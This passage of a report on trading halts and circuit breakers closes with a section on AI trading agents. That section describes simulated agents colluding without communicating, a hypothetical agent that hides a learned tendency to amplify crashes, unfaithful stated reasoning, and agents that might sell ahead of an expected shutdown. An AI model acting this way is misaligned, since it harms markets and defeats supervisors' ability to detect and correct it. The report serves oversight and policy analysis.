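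The pauses also slowed the recovery. Nadig reports that 60 per cent of them happened while prices were rising from their lows. According to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says*, part of the reason was a rule at NYSE Arca, which listed many of the funds. The rule limited how far the price in a reopening auction could be from the last trade.

Suppose a fund falls from 100 to 80 and pauses, and buyers immediately offer 95. If the auction price can be at most 5 per cent above the last trade, the fund reopens at 84. With a band of 5 per cent, it can then rise only to 88.20 before it pauses again. The next auction can go up to 92.61, after which the price can reach 95. Trading has stopped for ten minutes in total, even though buyers were offering 95 from the start.

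A fund industry representative quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* said that the five-minute pauses were too short for the underlying markets to stabilise, so trading in some funds soon paused again. The ICI, the American fund industry's trade association, blamed the lack of a common reopening procedure. The exchanges have since changed the plan so that trading does not resume anywhere until the listing exchange has held its auction, and the permitted price range widens if that auction has to be extended.

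### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5 per cent move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell by 5 per cent soon after lunch and trading paused. After trading resumed, the fall reached 7 per cent in less than ten minutes. On 7 January, the first pause came 12 minutes after the opening, and the market closed for the day about two minutes after it reopened. The authorities suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

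*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the pauses made prices slower to reflect what investors knew and added to volatility and speculation, rather than stabilising prices. The two thresholds were also very close together. After the first pause, everyone knew that another fall of about 2 per cent would stop trading until the next day, so anyone who might need to sell had a reason to do it at once.

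The American thresholds are further apart. In March 2020, as the COVID pandemic spread, the S&P 500 reached the 7 per cent threshold on four days but did not reach the 13 per cent threshold on any of them. This fits the idea that the gap between thresholds matters, but the two markets differ in many other ways. For example, small investors do much more of the trading in China.

### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

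*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this rush, which economists call the magnet effect, by comparing the same market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, as the price approaches the threshold, volatility rises sharply and trading increases, which makes the halt more likely. An earlier version of the paper (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) also found that a circuit breaker tends to lower share prices.

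Investors may sell before a halt because they can't sell during it. For example, an investor who has borrowed money can normally sell a little whenever the price falls, and so keep enough of their own money in the position. If bad news arrives during a halt, they may owe more than they own when the market reopens, so a cautious investor will sell beforehand. As the price approaches the threshold for a halt, each further fall makes people sell more, which raises the loop gain just when the circuit breaker is supposed to help.

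Chen and colleagues report that market data support the model. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found a related pattern in a small group of shares that reached their daily price ceiling during a market collapse. Each share's ceiling attracted its price more strongly when a market-wide halt was likely. By one measure, the attraction was six times as strong once the index came within 3 percentage points of the threshold for a halt.

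The model's clean comparison isn't possible in real markets. A price gets close to the threshold only when the market is already falling hard, and volatility and trading would be high then even without a circuit breaker. The warning indicator VPIN had the same problem. China is also an extreme case, because investors had never seen its new circuit breaker work.

Even a strong magnet effect wouldn't justify abolishing every pause. Being unable to sell for ten seconds or two minutes harms an investor much less than being locked in overnight, so there should be less of a rush to sell before a short pause. A less predictable trigger may also help. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, another theoretical paper, proposes halting trading when volatility, rather than price, reaches a certain level, which weakens the magnet effect in its model.

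Another objection is that some halts respond to real news. Chen told MIT Sloan he questioned whether the American market needed so many pauses during a major economic shock. If prices fall because companies are worth less, a pause can't restore them. It can only give investors time to work out how much less the companies are worth. A supervisor usually can't tell during the fall whether the news explains all of it.

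### A pause that may have made things worse: sterling, 7 October 2016

The pound began to fall just after midnight in London, when few people trade it. Early accounts put the fall against the dollar at about 6 per cent, but the BIS, which had records from the main trading platforms, found a fall of almost 9 per cent. Currencies trade on 60 or 70 electronic platforms as well as directly between banks. The sterling future listed on CME had circuit breakers, but the main platforms for trading the currency itself had none.

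In the first eight seconds, sellers got rid of £252 million against the dollar on Thomson Reuters Matching, a platform for dealers. The price fell by just under 1 per cent, but trading remained orderly. Then the futures market paused:

| Time | Sterling futures at CME | Price of £1 on Thomson Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| 00:07:03 | Open | $1.26 |
| 00:07:15 | Paused for ten seconds | $1.24 |
| 00:07:34 | Stuck at their lower limit for the day | $1.20 |
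| 00:07:41 | Stuck at their lower limit | $1.1491, the lowest price there |
| 00:09:29 | Halted for two minutes | Recovering, but with few orders |
| 00:20 | Open | About $1.23 |

Sterling futures traded without restrictions for only about 32 seconds of the almost five minutes between the start of the first pause and the end of the last. Some market makers use the futures price to price sterling itself, and use the futures to hedge. Without them, these market makers either widened the gap between their buy and sell prices or left the market. Several platforms briefly had no orders to buy sterling.

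The gap between buy and sell prices barely changed until about a second before the pause, which fits the idea that the pause made the fall worse. But the pause was a response to a sudden drop, and that drop alone could have scared off market makers. BIS could not separate the two effects. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (2018), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, also describes the pause's importance as hard to judge. Sterling futures normally account for only 5 to 10 per cent of trading in the currency, though probably more when the rest of the market is thin.

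There was also a lot of automatic selling. Banks that have sold certain options on sterling must sell more of the currency as it falls, to protect themselves. The BIS estimated that this hedging and clients' stop-loss orders could have required sales of up to £3.5 billion, compared with just over £2 billion that actually traded on the two main venues in those ten minutes. Most of these sales would have been complete once sterling fell to about its low, so the fall may have ended because the sellers had finished.

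During the twelve-minute swing in US Treasury prices in October 2014, futures trading never stopped, and buy and sell prices stayed close together. That episode took place in busy hours, so comparing it with the sterling fall can't settle whether pauses cause harm. But a pause interrupts a loop only if it covers the markets the loop runs through. BIS noted that in both the sterling fall and August 2015, some parts of a connected market stopped while others continued, which may have made matters worse.

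American exchanges expect to begin overnight trading in shares on 6 December 2026, according to a letter from the LULD Plan. The SEC has approved price bands for the hours from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading* explains that the bands, as proposed, are fixed at 20 per cent, with no automatic pauses. The listing exchange can choose to halt a share, but the halt then lasts for the rest of the night because there may be too few traders for a reopening auction. Someone will have to be on duty to make that decision, and an unnecessary halt could prevent investors from selling for hours.

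### Crypto liquidations without a common pause

On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened new 100 per cent tariffs on Chinese goods. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply within the hour. Many investors held them through derivatives bought with borrowed money, and the exchanges' programs closed those positions as soon as the investors' own money ran low. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of these forced closures, or liquidations, in 24 hours. It thought the true figure was higher, because the largest exchange, Binance, doesn't publish all of its liquidations as they happen.

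These liquidations work like the margin selling described earlier, except that no broker is there to give a client until the next day to pay. Each exchange runs its own program, and no exchange or regulator can pause all of them. CME would stop its own bitcoin futures for two minutes after a 10 per cent move in an hour, but that rule doesn't apply to other exchanges.

The causes are still in dispute. Critics of Binance, including the founder of its competitor OKX, blamed the way it had promoted USDe, a token meant to be worth one dollar that investors could use as security for loans. USDe fell to about 65 cents on Binance while staying close to a dollar elsewhere, so investors who had pledged it on Binance no longer had enough security. Binance compensated some customers but blamed the tariff news, heavy borrowing and the withdrawal of market makers. It said the market had hit its low before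 USDe lost its value. If so, the token could have added to the liquidations but could not have started the fall.

It is unclear whether a common pause would have helped. It would have stopped the programs from selling to each other, and given investors time to add money and market makers time to check the price of USDe. But the tariff threat was real news. A pause on Binance alone would also have removed the most important reference price for everyone else, as the futures pause may have done for sterling.

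### Speed bumps and batch auctions

Some exchanges slow trading down all the time instead of stopping it in an emergency. The best-known speed bump belongs to IEX, an American share exchange, which sends orders through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable. The cable delays orders by 350 microseconds (Johnson, 2017, *To slow, or not to slow?*).

The delay affects races to trade against stale quotes, because IEX's computer sees price changes on other exchanges without the delay and can update certain orders before a fast trader's order comes out of the cable. It is too short to help a human supervisor, who needs about a second to respond, nearly 3,000 times as long as the delay.

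A speed bump slows a runaway interaction too little to give people time to intervene. If programs react to each other every 29 microseconds and the loop gain is 1.2, the moves double in size about every 0.1 milliseconds. A speed bump that adds 350 microseconds to each round lengthens the doubling time to about 1.4 milliseconds. The gain stays the same, so the moves still grow just as large, but slightly later.

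Delays can also have side effects. Johnson gives an example from trading in Suncor, an energy company, when late price reports from several exchanges arrived in bunches. He suggests that programs mistook each bunch for a burst of new activity and reacted to it, because the price changed direction a few milliseconds later. The example covers only half a second of trading, from before IEX introduced its delay, so it shows at most what can happen. Johnson's main point was that nobody knew how such delays would affect the whole market, partly because most researchers could not afford detailed data.

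*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a fixed interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them at a single price. This design is meant to end the speed races between traders, which Budish later helped to measure on the London Stock Exchange.

Suppose a market maker is offering shares at 100.01 when news raises their value to 100.05. In continuous trading, the fastest program buys at 100.01 and makes four cents a share. In a batch auction, several programs have time to send orders for the same batch, and they bid the price up to near 100.05. The market maker loses almost nothing and can afford to offer more shares at better prices. This would add liquidity and could lower the loop gain.

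But an auction every tenth of a second still allows ten rounds of reactions per second. At a gain of 1.2, the moves would double about every 0.4 seconds, or about 26 times during a ten-second human response. To limit them to one doubling in ten seconds, the auctions would have to be about 2.6 seconds apart. Batch auctions may make runaway interactions less likely by improving liquidity, but the intervals that Budish and colleagues had in mind are far too short for anyone to intervene between auctions.

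### How much time people need

A pause of five or ten seconds, like the E-mini's in 2010, mainly helps programs and those people who have decided in advance what to do. The alert alone can take five seconds, so a supervisor may have almost no time left to press a button.

Other episodes in this report suggest how much people could do in a longer pause:

| Length | What staff could plausibly do |
|---|---|
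| 5 to 10 seconds | Use a kill switch, if they have practised and are already watching |
| 2 minutes | Compare their positions with what they expect and check that their data are up to date |
| 5 minutes | Find and cancel a faulty order of their own, and call the exchange or a broker |
| 15 minutes | Get approval from senior staff, raise money for margin calls and contact possible buyers |

These are estimates, and slow firms would miss them. The trader at Citigroup needed more than three minutes to cancel the mistaken order after noticing something was wrong, and Tyler Capital took almost half an hour to stop its programs when its cables failed.

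There is little direct evidence about what people do while a market is paused. The best comes from firms that stopped trading voluntarily. When sterling fell in 2016, these stops lasted between two and 30 minutes, and many firms needed a manager's approval to start again. A ten-second pause in sterling futures therefore ended long before many market makers could return. The staff on duty were often less experienced with sterling and had lower risk limits. Some also worried that trading at such unusual prices might break conduct rules. Many firms told BIS they were content to have stayed out, even though they could have made money by buying at the lowest prices.

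Traders had a clearer way to return to the market in January 2015, after the Swiss central bank stopped holding down the franc and it rose by about 41 per cent against the euro in 20 minutes. Automated market makers withdrew, and some traders went back to dealing by telephone. According to BIS, the market stabilised when the central bank began to trade within a range of prices, which gave others the confidence to return. Firms then had a price they could rely on as well as time, so they adjusted their electronic tools and switched them back on.

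Without such a buyer, an exchange can at least avoid reopening on a fixed schedule. CME's computer and European volatility auctions already extend a pause if the expected price is still too far away. An exchange could also check whether enough buy orders have returned to the book. But a market maker can cancel those orders as soon as trading resumes, so staff would still have to watch the first seconds of trading.

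## Trading agents that learn or reason in language

When a conventional trading bot sells, its owners can usually look up the rule it followed, such as selling 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume. An AI trading agent may have no such rule, because its behaviour comes from training data or from a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. Its developers chose its goal, data or written instructions, but didn't decide what it would do at each price.

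A supervisor can still measure the agent's orders and switch it off, but will find it much harder to predict how the agent will react to other programs or to tell whether a strange trade is a fault.

### What firms let AI agents do

Few firms seem to let such agents trade by themselves. The main evidence for Britain is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey carried out jointly with the FCA. Of the 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and others that responded, 105 answered the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results:

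| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, so that some actions need a person's approval | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement (broad autonomy) | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one firm can use several kinds of agent. They also cover every use of agents, most commonly office work and coding. The 2 per cent of firms using agents with broad autonomy amounts to about two firms, and their agents may have nothing to do with trading. No more than 9 per cent of firms used agents, or expected to within the next year, for sensitive activities such as executing trades or initiating payments.

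Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that these figures describe only the firms that took part in the survey. Insurers have little reason to use trading agents, so the share among trading firms could be higher. The survey probably also leaves out ordinary trading bots, which have acted without human approval for decades.

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times article. Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups and 78 of their licensed companies in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that 30 per cent already used agents, mostly for tasks such as finding information and writing software, but also for some trading-related work.

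Firms have a commercial reason to be careful, since an unpredictable agent can lose their money. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech by a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, cites a Dutch survey of firms that trade with their own money. Most of their machine learning applied simple statistics to recent prices and the order book, without neural networks. Some firms used more complex models to find trading signals, then wrote the signals into conventional programs. AI can therefore influence trades even when conventional programs make them, and staff can still look up the rules those programs follow.

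Most of what researchers know about groups of AI trading agents comes from simulations. But Lopez-Lira, in the slides *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, mentions a deployed portfolio with 50 million under management that uses strategies based on a language model.

### Collusion without communication

Many learning programs use reinforcement learning. They try different actions, score each one by the profit that follows, and repeat those that score well. If several such programs trade in the same market, each one's profit depends on what the others have learned.

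Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which "informed AI speculators", programs with private information about an asset's value, learned how to trade on that information. According to Hall's summary of their 2024 paper, the programs in some environments earned almost as much as a full cartel would have. They had no way to agree to cooperate, and nobody had told them to.

They reached this result in two ways, depending on how much of the trading was noise, meaning trades unrelated to the asset's value. With little noise, they learned price-trigger strategies. In an example with invented numbers, two programs regularly receive the same good news about a share. If both buy heavily, the price jumps at once and each earns $30,000. If both buy slowly, each earns $50,000. If only one buys heavily, it earns $70,000 that time.

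A program with a price-trigger strategy buys slowly until the price jumps more than it should, which suggests that the other program has bought heavily. It then buys heavily at the next three opportunities. The program that bought heavily first gains $20,000 once and loses $20,000 three times, so it learns to hold back. It only needs to learn that heavy buying leads to lower profits later, which requires no concept of an agreement or even of a competitor.

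When there is a lot of noise, a program can't infer enough from the price about what the other program did, so price triggers don't work. The programs instead learned to trade too cautiously, which also kept profits high.

A supervisor at either firm would see steady profits and modest orders. Investigators usually look for collusion in messages between the people involved, but there would be none. The programs are restraining each other, so this isn't a runaway interaction, but it can make one more likely. In the simulation, collusion reduced liquidity, which raises the loop gain. An unrelated sale might also move the price past the trigger, and both programs would then start trading heavily at the same moment.

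The simulation shows that collusion can emerge without communication, but not that it has happened in a real market. Simulated programs can practise against the same opponents for as long as the researchers like. In a real market, firms change their programs, and a new competitor can buy what the others are holding back from buying. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, cites an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which language-model agents that set prices for competing sellers also learned to collude.

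Hall worries about a more active version. In his thought experiment, an agent called Flo makes money by predicting other traders' orders. If Flo earns the most when markets are unstable, it may learn to amplify any shock, and nothing in its behaviour on a normal day would reveal this. Human traders can have the same incentive, which market abuse rules are meant to counter, but they usually know when they are trying to make a fall worse. If Flo were doing so, it's possible that nobody at the firm would know.

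### A run on a simulated fund

Anand and colleagues tested two kinds of AI investor on the same decision, whether to take their money out of a mutual fund early. If many do, the fund has to sell assets cheaply, which hurts those who stay.

A small example shows why this is difficult. Ten investors can each withdraw $100 now or wait. Waiting pays $110 if everyone else waits, and $2 less for each investor who withdraws. An investor who expects fewer than five of the other nine to withdraw should wait, and one who expects more than five to withdraw should do the same as them. Everyone waiting and everyone withdrawing are therefore both stable outcomes. This would change if the $110 were $120, which would make waiting better whatever the others did, or $95, which would make withdrawing better.

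The first kind of investor used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a score, Q, for each action and updates it after each result:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × payoff

The learning rate, α, determines how much the latest result counts. The full formula also includes expected future payoffs. The second kind of investor was a language model that read a description of the situation and reasoned about what to do.

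When there was no risk of default and everyone knew how good the fund's investments were, both kinds behaved as economic theory predicts if the investments were clearly good or clearly bad. They differed in three other situations:

| Situation | Theory | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows how good the investments are, and the best choice depends on the others | All leave or all stay | They move together, switching at a sharp threshold | They disagree about what others will do, so only some leave |
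| The investments may default, but the average return is the same | No change | Too many leave, even when the investments are strong | Almost no change |
| Each investor has slightly different private information | Everyone leaves below a certain threshold | Some leave and some stay, with too many leaving | They coordinate close to the predicted threshold |

The excessive withdrawals in the second row come from what psychologists call the hot stove effect. In an invented example, waiting pays $110 nineteen times out of twenty and nothing the other time. The average is $104.50, so waiting beats taking out $100. After a long run of good results, the score for waiting is close to 110. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single default reduces it to 99, and the program starts withdrawing. One more good result would raise the score to 100.1, but unless the program sometimes waits anyway, the score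 stays at 99 and it keeps withdrawing, even though waiting is still the better choice.

A learning program that has bought every dip for a year might stop buying after one bad afternoon, although nobody has changed its code. A supervisor could easily misread this change. If many firms' programs traded through the same afternoon, many might stop buying at once, and the next seller would find fewer buyers.

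The language models' results are more surprising. Although the models received identical prompts, they reached different conclusions because they made different predictions about what the others would do. Their reasoning was sound, but the outcome was hard to anticipate.

The experiment has no order book and no prices that change from second to second, so it provides little direct evidence about flash crashes. It is more relevant to slower runs on funds or banks, where investors decide whether to withdraw their money before others do. The experiment also tested only particular programs. A Q-learning program that explored more would suffer less from the hot stove effect, and a newer language model might form different beliefs.

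### Do similar agents react alike?

Regulators' main fear about AI agents is herding, where many agents react to the same signal in the same way. In the speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) warned that agents which respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis. In November 2026, the Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information or interact with each other, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

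Agents don't have to act identically for this to matter. Imagine 100 agents that each buy or sell 100 shares, with both choices equally likely. If they decide independently, most of their orders cancel out. The table shows the typical imbalance (the standard deviation) as their decisions become more correlated:

| Correlation between any two agents | Typical net purchase or sale |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 shares |
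| 0.1 | 3,300 shares |
| 0.5 | 7,100 shares |
| 1 | 10,000 shares |

A correlation of 0.1 would be almost impossible to notice by comparing two agents, but it more than triples the imbalance the market has to absorb.

Hall expects AI to make traders more alike over time. Investors move their money to whichever strategy performs best, so once firms agree on the best way to build a trading model, they will have little reason to pay for a different one. He compares this to the 1990s, when many firms copied the hedge fund LTCM, which almost collapsed in 1998. People's limited ability to process information is an advantage here, because it leads them to notice different things and make different mistakes. But Hall calls his view an intuition, and accepts that agents with different data, settings and time horizons could be as varied as human traders, and that AI may at first make markets more diverse.

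Trading agents can behave similarly because firms use the same suppliers of AI models. In the British survey, the three largest providers of access to models accounted for 54 per cent of firms' relationships with such providers, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). This figure covers all uses of AI, so it doesn't show how similar trading agents would be. But an update by one supplier could change the behaviour of agents at many firms overnight. A firm can test the new version first if the supplier allows it. It can also suspend its own agent, an ability that ESMA's 2026 briefing recommends firms have. But it won't know how competitors' agents have changed.

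The fund experiment gives some reason to doubt that a shared model is enough to cause herding. The identically prompted language models made different decisions when they all had the same information, and acted alike when each had a slightly different private signal. If the model alone determined the decision, one would expect almost the opposite. The result suggests that supervisors should pay attention to the information agents receive and their beliefs about each other, as well as which model they use.

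Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, put language models into a simulation closer to a stock market, with a persistent order book, limit and market orders, partly filled orders and dividends. The agents had different strategies, information and amounts of money, and they explained each decision in ordinary language. They consistently followed their assigned strategies. This is reassuring for a firm that wants a predictable agent, but it doesn't prevent a runaway interaction, because an agent that follows an instruction to sell when prices fall will feed a loop of falling prices and further selling.

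FreedomIntelligence's *TwinMarket Financial AI Simulation* describes a market whose language-model investors also respond to social signals, which could let researchers study how rumours spread. Anand and colleagues cite work by Gao and colleagues in which varied language-model investors produced price movements similar to those in real markets. This similarity is weak evidence that the agents behave like real traders, because very different kinds of traders can produce similar price movements.

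BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) is a collaboration between the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It will put language-model agents in charge of simulated investment portfolios and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to learn how the agents interpret information, how they respond to limits on what they may hold, and what makes their decisions more or less correlated. They will also study amplification under stress and ways to influence the agents' behaviour, according to BIS's *Project Logos* poster.

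The project was still under way in June 2026. Herding also happens without AI, so the comparison with rule-based managers should help show whether language models make it worse. But the project studies how investors divide their money between assets, which people usually decide over days or longer, so its results might not apply to agents that trade every few seconds.

### Explanations that staff cannot check

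Knight Capital's staff could have found the fault by reading the code. But a neural network turns inputs into outputs through millions or billions of numerical weights, and a person can learn almost nothing about what it will do next by reading them.

Hall illustrates the problem with a well-known image-recognition experiment. Researchers changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people saw no difference, but a neural network then identified the animal as a gibbon with great confidence. A trading model might similarly switch from buying to selling because of a tiny change in prices. A supervisor would find it very hard to tell whether the switch was an error or a response to something real that people couldn't see.

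Some tools produce a simplified explanation of a model, for example by estimating how much each input contributed to a decision. But models that behave differently can share the same simple explanation. Hall therefore argues that managers can't excuse a failure by saying the model didn't behave as the explanation predicted. If they chose a complex model over a simple one, they are responsible for the effects of the extra complexity.

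Language models seem to offer a way around this because they can write out their reasoning. Anand and colleagues used that text to infer what each agent believed about the others. They analysed the reasoning that led to the decision instead of questioning the agent afterwards, since its answer might be an invented justification. Even the original reasoning may leave out something that affected the decision.

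A truthful explanation wouldn't necessarily reveal a runaway interaction either. During a crash, an agent might write that it is selling because the price is falling quickly on high volume and other traders may know something. That is a sensible reason, and perhaps fifty agents at other firms would write much the same, without mentioning that their own sales are causing the fall. To see that, a supervisor would need the reasoning of agents at several firms, which is even more sensitive than their orders.

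If staff can't predict what an agent will do by reading it, they have to test it. Hall recommends simulated markets with many agents, deliberately difficult scenarios, and tests that look for hidden tendencies such as Flo's. Tests would also have to continue after deployment, because an agent that keeps learning can lose old knowledge when it acquires new, and other agents can influence what it learns.

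Tests can easily miss rare faults. If an agent does something dangerous in one decision out of 1,000, a test of 500 decisions will miss it about 61 per cent of the time. A firm would need to test about 3,000 decisions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. Fifty agents with this fault that each make 500 decisions a day would make about 25 dangerous decisions a day. These figures apply only if the test resembles the real market, and a firm has to guess how its competitors' agents behave.

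Hall also wants tests to show whether an agent follows the rules for their own sake or only avoids getting caught. He mentions, as one approach, training agents on a written set of principles, which could include a regulator's or exchange's rulebook. This might help with market abuse, but rulebooks mostly cover the conduct of one firm, so an agent can obey every rule and still take part in a runaway loop.

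### Do slower agents give people more time?

Language models take much longer to decide than conventional trading programs. If an agent needs five seconds to read the latest information and choose an order, a loop between such agents completes a round every five seconds instead of every few microseconds. At a loop gain of 1.2, the doubling time is 19 seconds. A supervisor who responds in ten seconds would stop the loop before it doubled, so the argument that humans react too slowly is much weaker for these agents.

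But correlated decisions can use up that time, because they raise the gain. In the earlier example, each program that sells when the price falls adds 0.06 to the gain. If only ten of them react to a particular fall, the loop dies out. If 40 react together, it grows extremely quickly, even at five seconds a round:

| Agents that react to the same fall | Loop gain | Size of a round after 10 seconds | Size of a round after 30 seconds |
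|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.4 times the first | 0.05 times the first |
| 20 | 1.2 | 1.4 times the first | 3 times the first |
| 40 | 2.4 | 5.8 times the first | 191 times the first |

The market would run out of buyers, or the agents would run out of things to sell, long before the last figure was reached. A supervisor who responds in ten seconds could still limit the damage in the third case, but one who needs 30 seconds to diagnose the problem probably could not.

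The slow agents would also share the market with fast programs. When 40 agents finish reading the same news at about the same time, their orders arrive together. Conventional market makers may withdraw within microseconds, and stop-loss orders can start their own fast loop. The agents' slowness gives people time to act before the first wave of orders, if they know it is coming, but not after it. An agent may also hand its trades to an ordinary execution algorithm, which would react to the market at its usual speed.

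Anand and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Danielsson and Uthemann in which AI makes the change from calm to crisis more abrupt because it is fast, processes information better and relies on common data. If this is right, supervisors could have long quiet periods and then get less warning of a crisis than they do now.

Human approval is more practical for slower agents. Waiting ten seconds for a person ruins a strategy that depends on microseconds, but it only triples the decision time of an agent that already takes five seconds. The number of decisions is the bigger obstacle. An agent that decides every five seconds makes 12 decisions a minute, and a person who needs ten seconds for each can approve only six.

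The firm could ask for approval only of unusual decisions, such as very large orders. In the British survey, 22 per cent of firms reported this kind of conditional autonomy, though not necessarily for trading. If one decision in 100 needs approval, a person could in theory handle 50 agents, but this assumes that the requests are spread evenly. If all 50 agents react to the same event and ask for approval together, the last request waits more than eight minutes. Herding would overload the person checking when the check was most needed, and someone with 49 requests waiting may start approving them without reading, as the Citigroup trader did with hundreds of warnings.

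A firm could avoid the worst of this by letting orders lapse unless someone approves them in time. If a new purchase or speculative sale lapsed, the cost would usually be a missed profit, but if a hedge lapsed, the firm would keep a risk it meant to shed.

### Approval, responsibility and a switch for the whole market

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden said of both payments and trading that existing rules were not designed for autonomous agents, and that firms probably can't expect a person to approve everything an agent does. The figures above support her second point for frequent, small decisions, but they don't rule out approval for large, infrequent ones. In ordinary algorithmic trading, firms stopped having a person approve each order long ago.

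According to HK01, Hong Kong's regulator similarly wants controls in proportion to an agent's powers and potential impact, without requiring a person to approve every output or action. It wants firms to set clear goals, define what data an agent may use and what it may do, and have effective ways to monitor it and step in.

Officials disagree more about whether this needs new rules. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* described Breeden's speech as a possible change of course after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were enough. Breeden herself was more cautious, saying that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks "may be needed".

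Hall, who was about to leave the Financial Policy Committee, returned to the subject in a speech published on 11 November 2026. Legal 500 reports that he described a "new age of delegation" but argued that delegation is an old problem, because clients have always had to worry that the people acting for them might have different interests. He stressed governance, transparency, accountability and making sure agents comply with existing regulations, and did not call for new ones.

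Holding managers responsible gives them a strong reason to test an agent, limit its powers and keep a working kill switch, all of which Hall recommended in 2024. This approach works best when one firm's agent is clearly at fault. In a runaway interaction, every manager may be able to show that their own agent was tested, stayed within its limits and had good reasons for each trade, so somebody also has to watch the agents as a group.

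*The Mills Review*, an FCA report on AI in retail finance, says that as agents begin to act instead of only giving advice, the risk shifts from harm within one firm to harm across the system. It calls for the regulator to have its own AI tools to detect such risks. These tools could search far more data than a person can, but, like earlier warning systems, they would have few real crises to learn from. If they used the same models as the agents they were monitoring, they might also overlook the same things.

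Breeden also asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Existing circuit breakers stop everyone on an exchange, whatever the cause. A switch aimed only at AI agents would let other traders continue, including those who might want to buy.

For such a switch to work, exchanges would have to know which orders came from AI agents, and preferably which model each agent used. European firms must already be able to trace an order to the algorithm responsible, but exchanges would need this information for all firms before a crisis. Firms would also have to report when they replaced a model.

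Even with perfect labels, shutting off the agents would lower the loop gain only if their share of the selling were larger than their share of the buy orders, as with one firm's kill switch. Whoever controls the switch would need to know within seconds which share was larger, and agents that had learned to expect a shutdown might already be selling.
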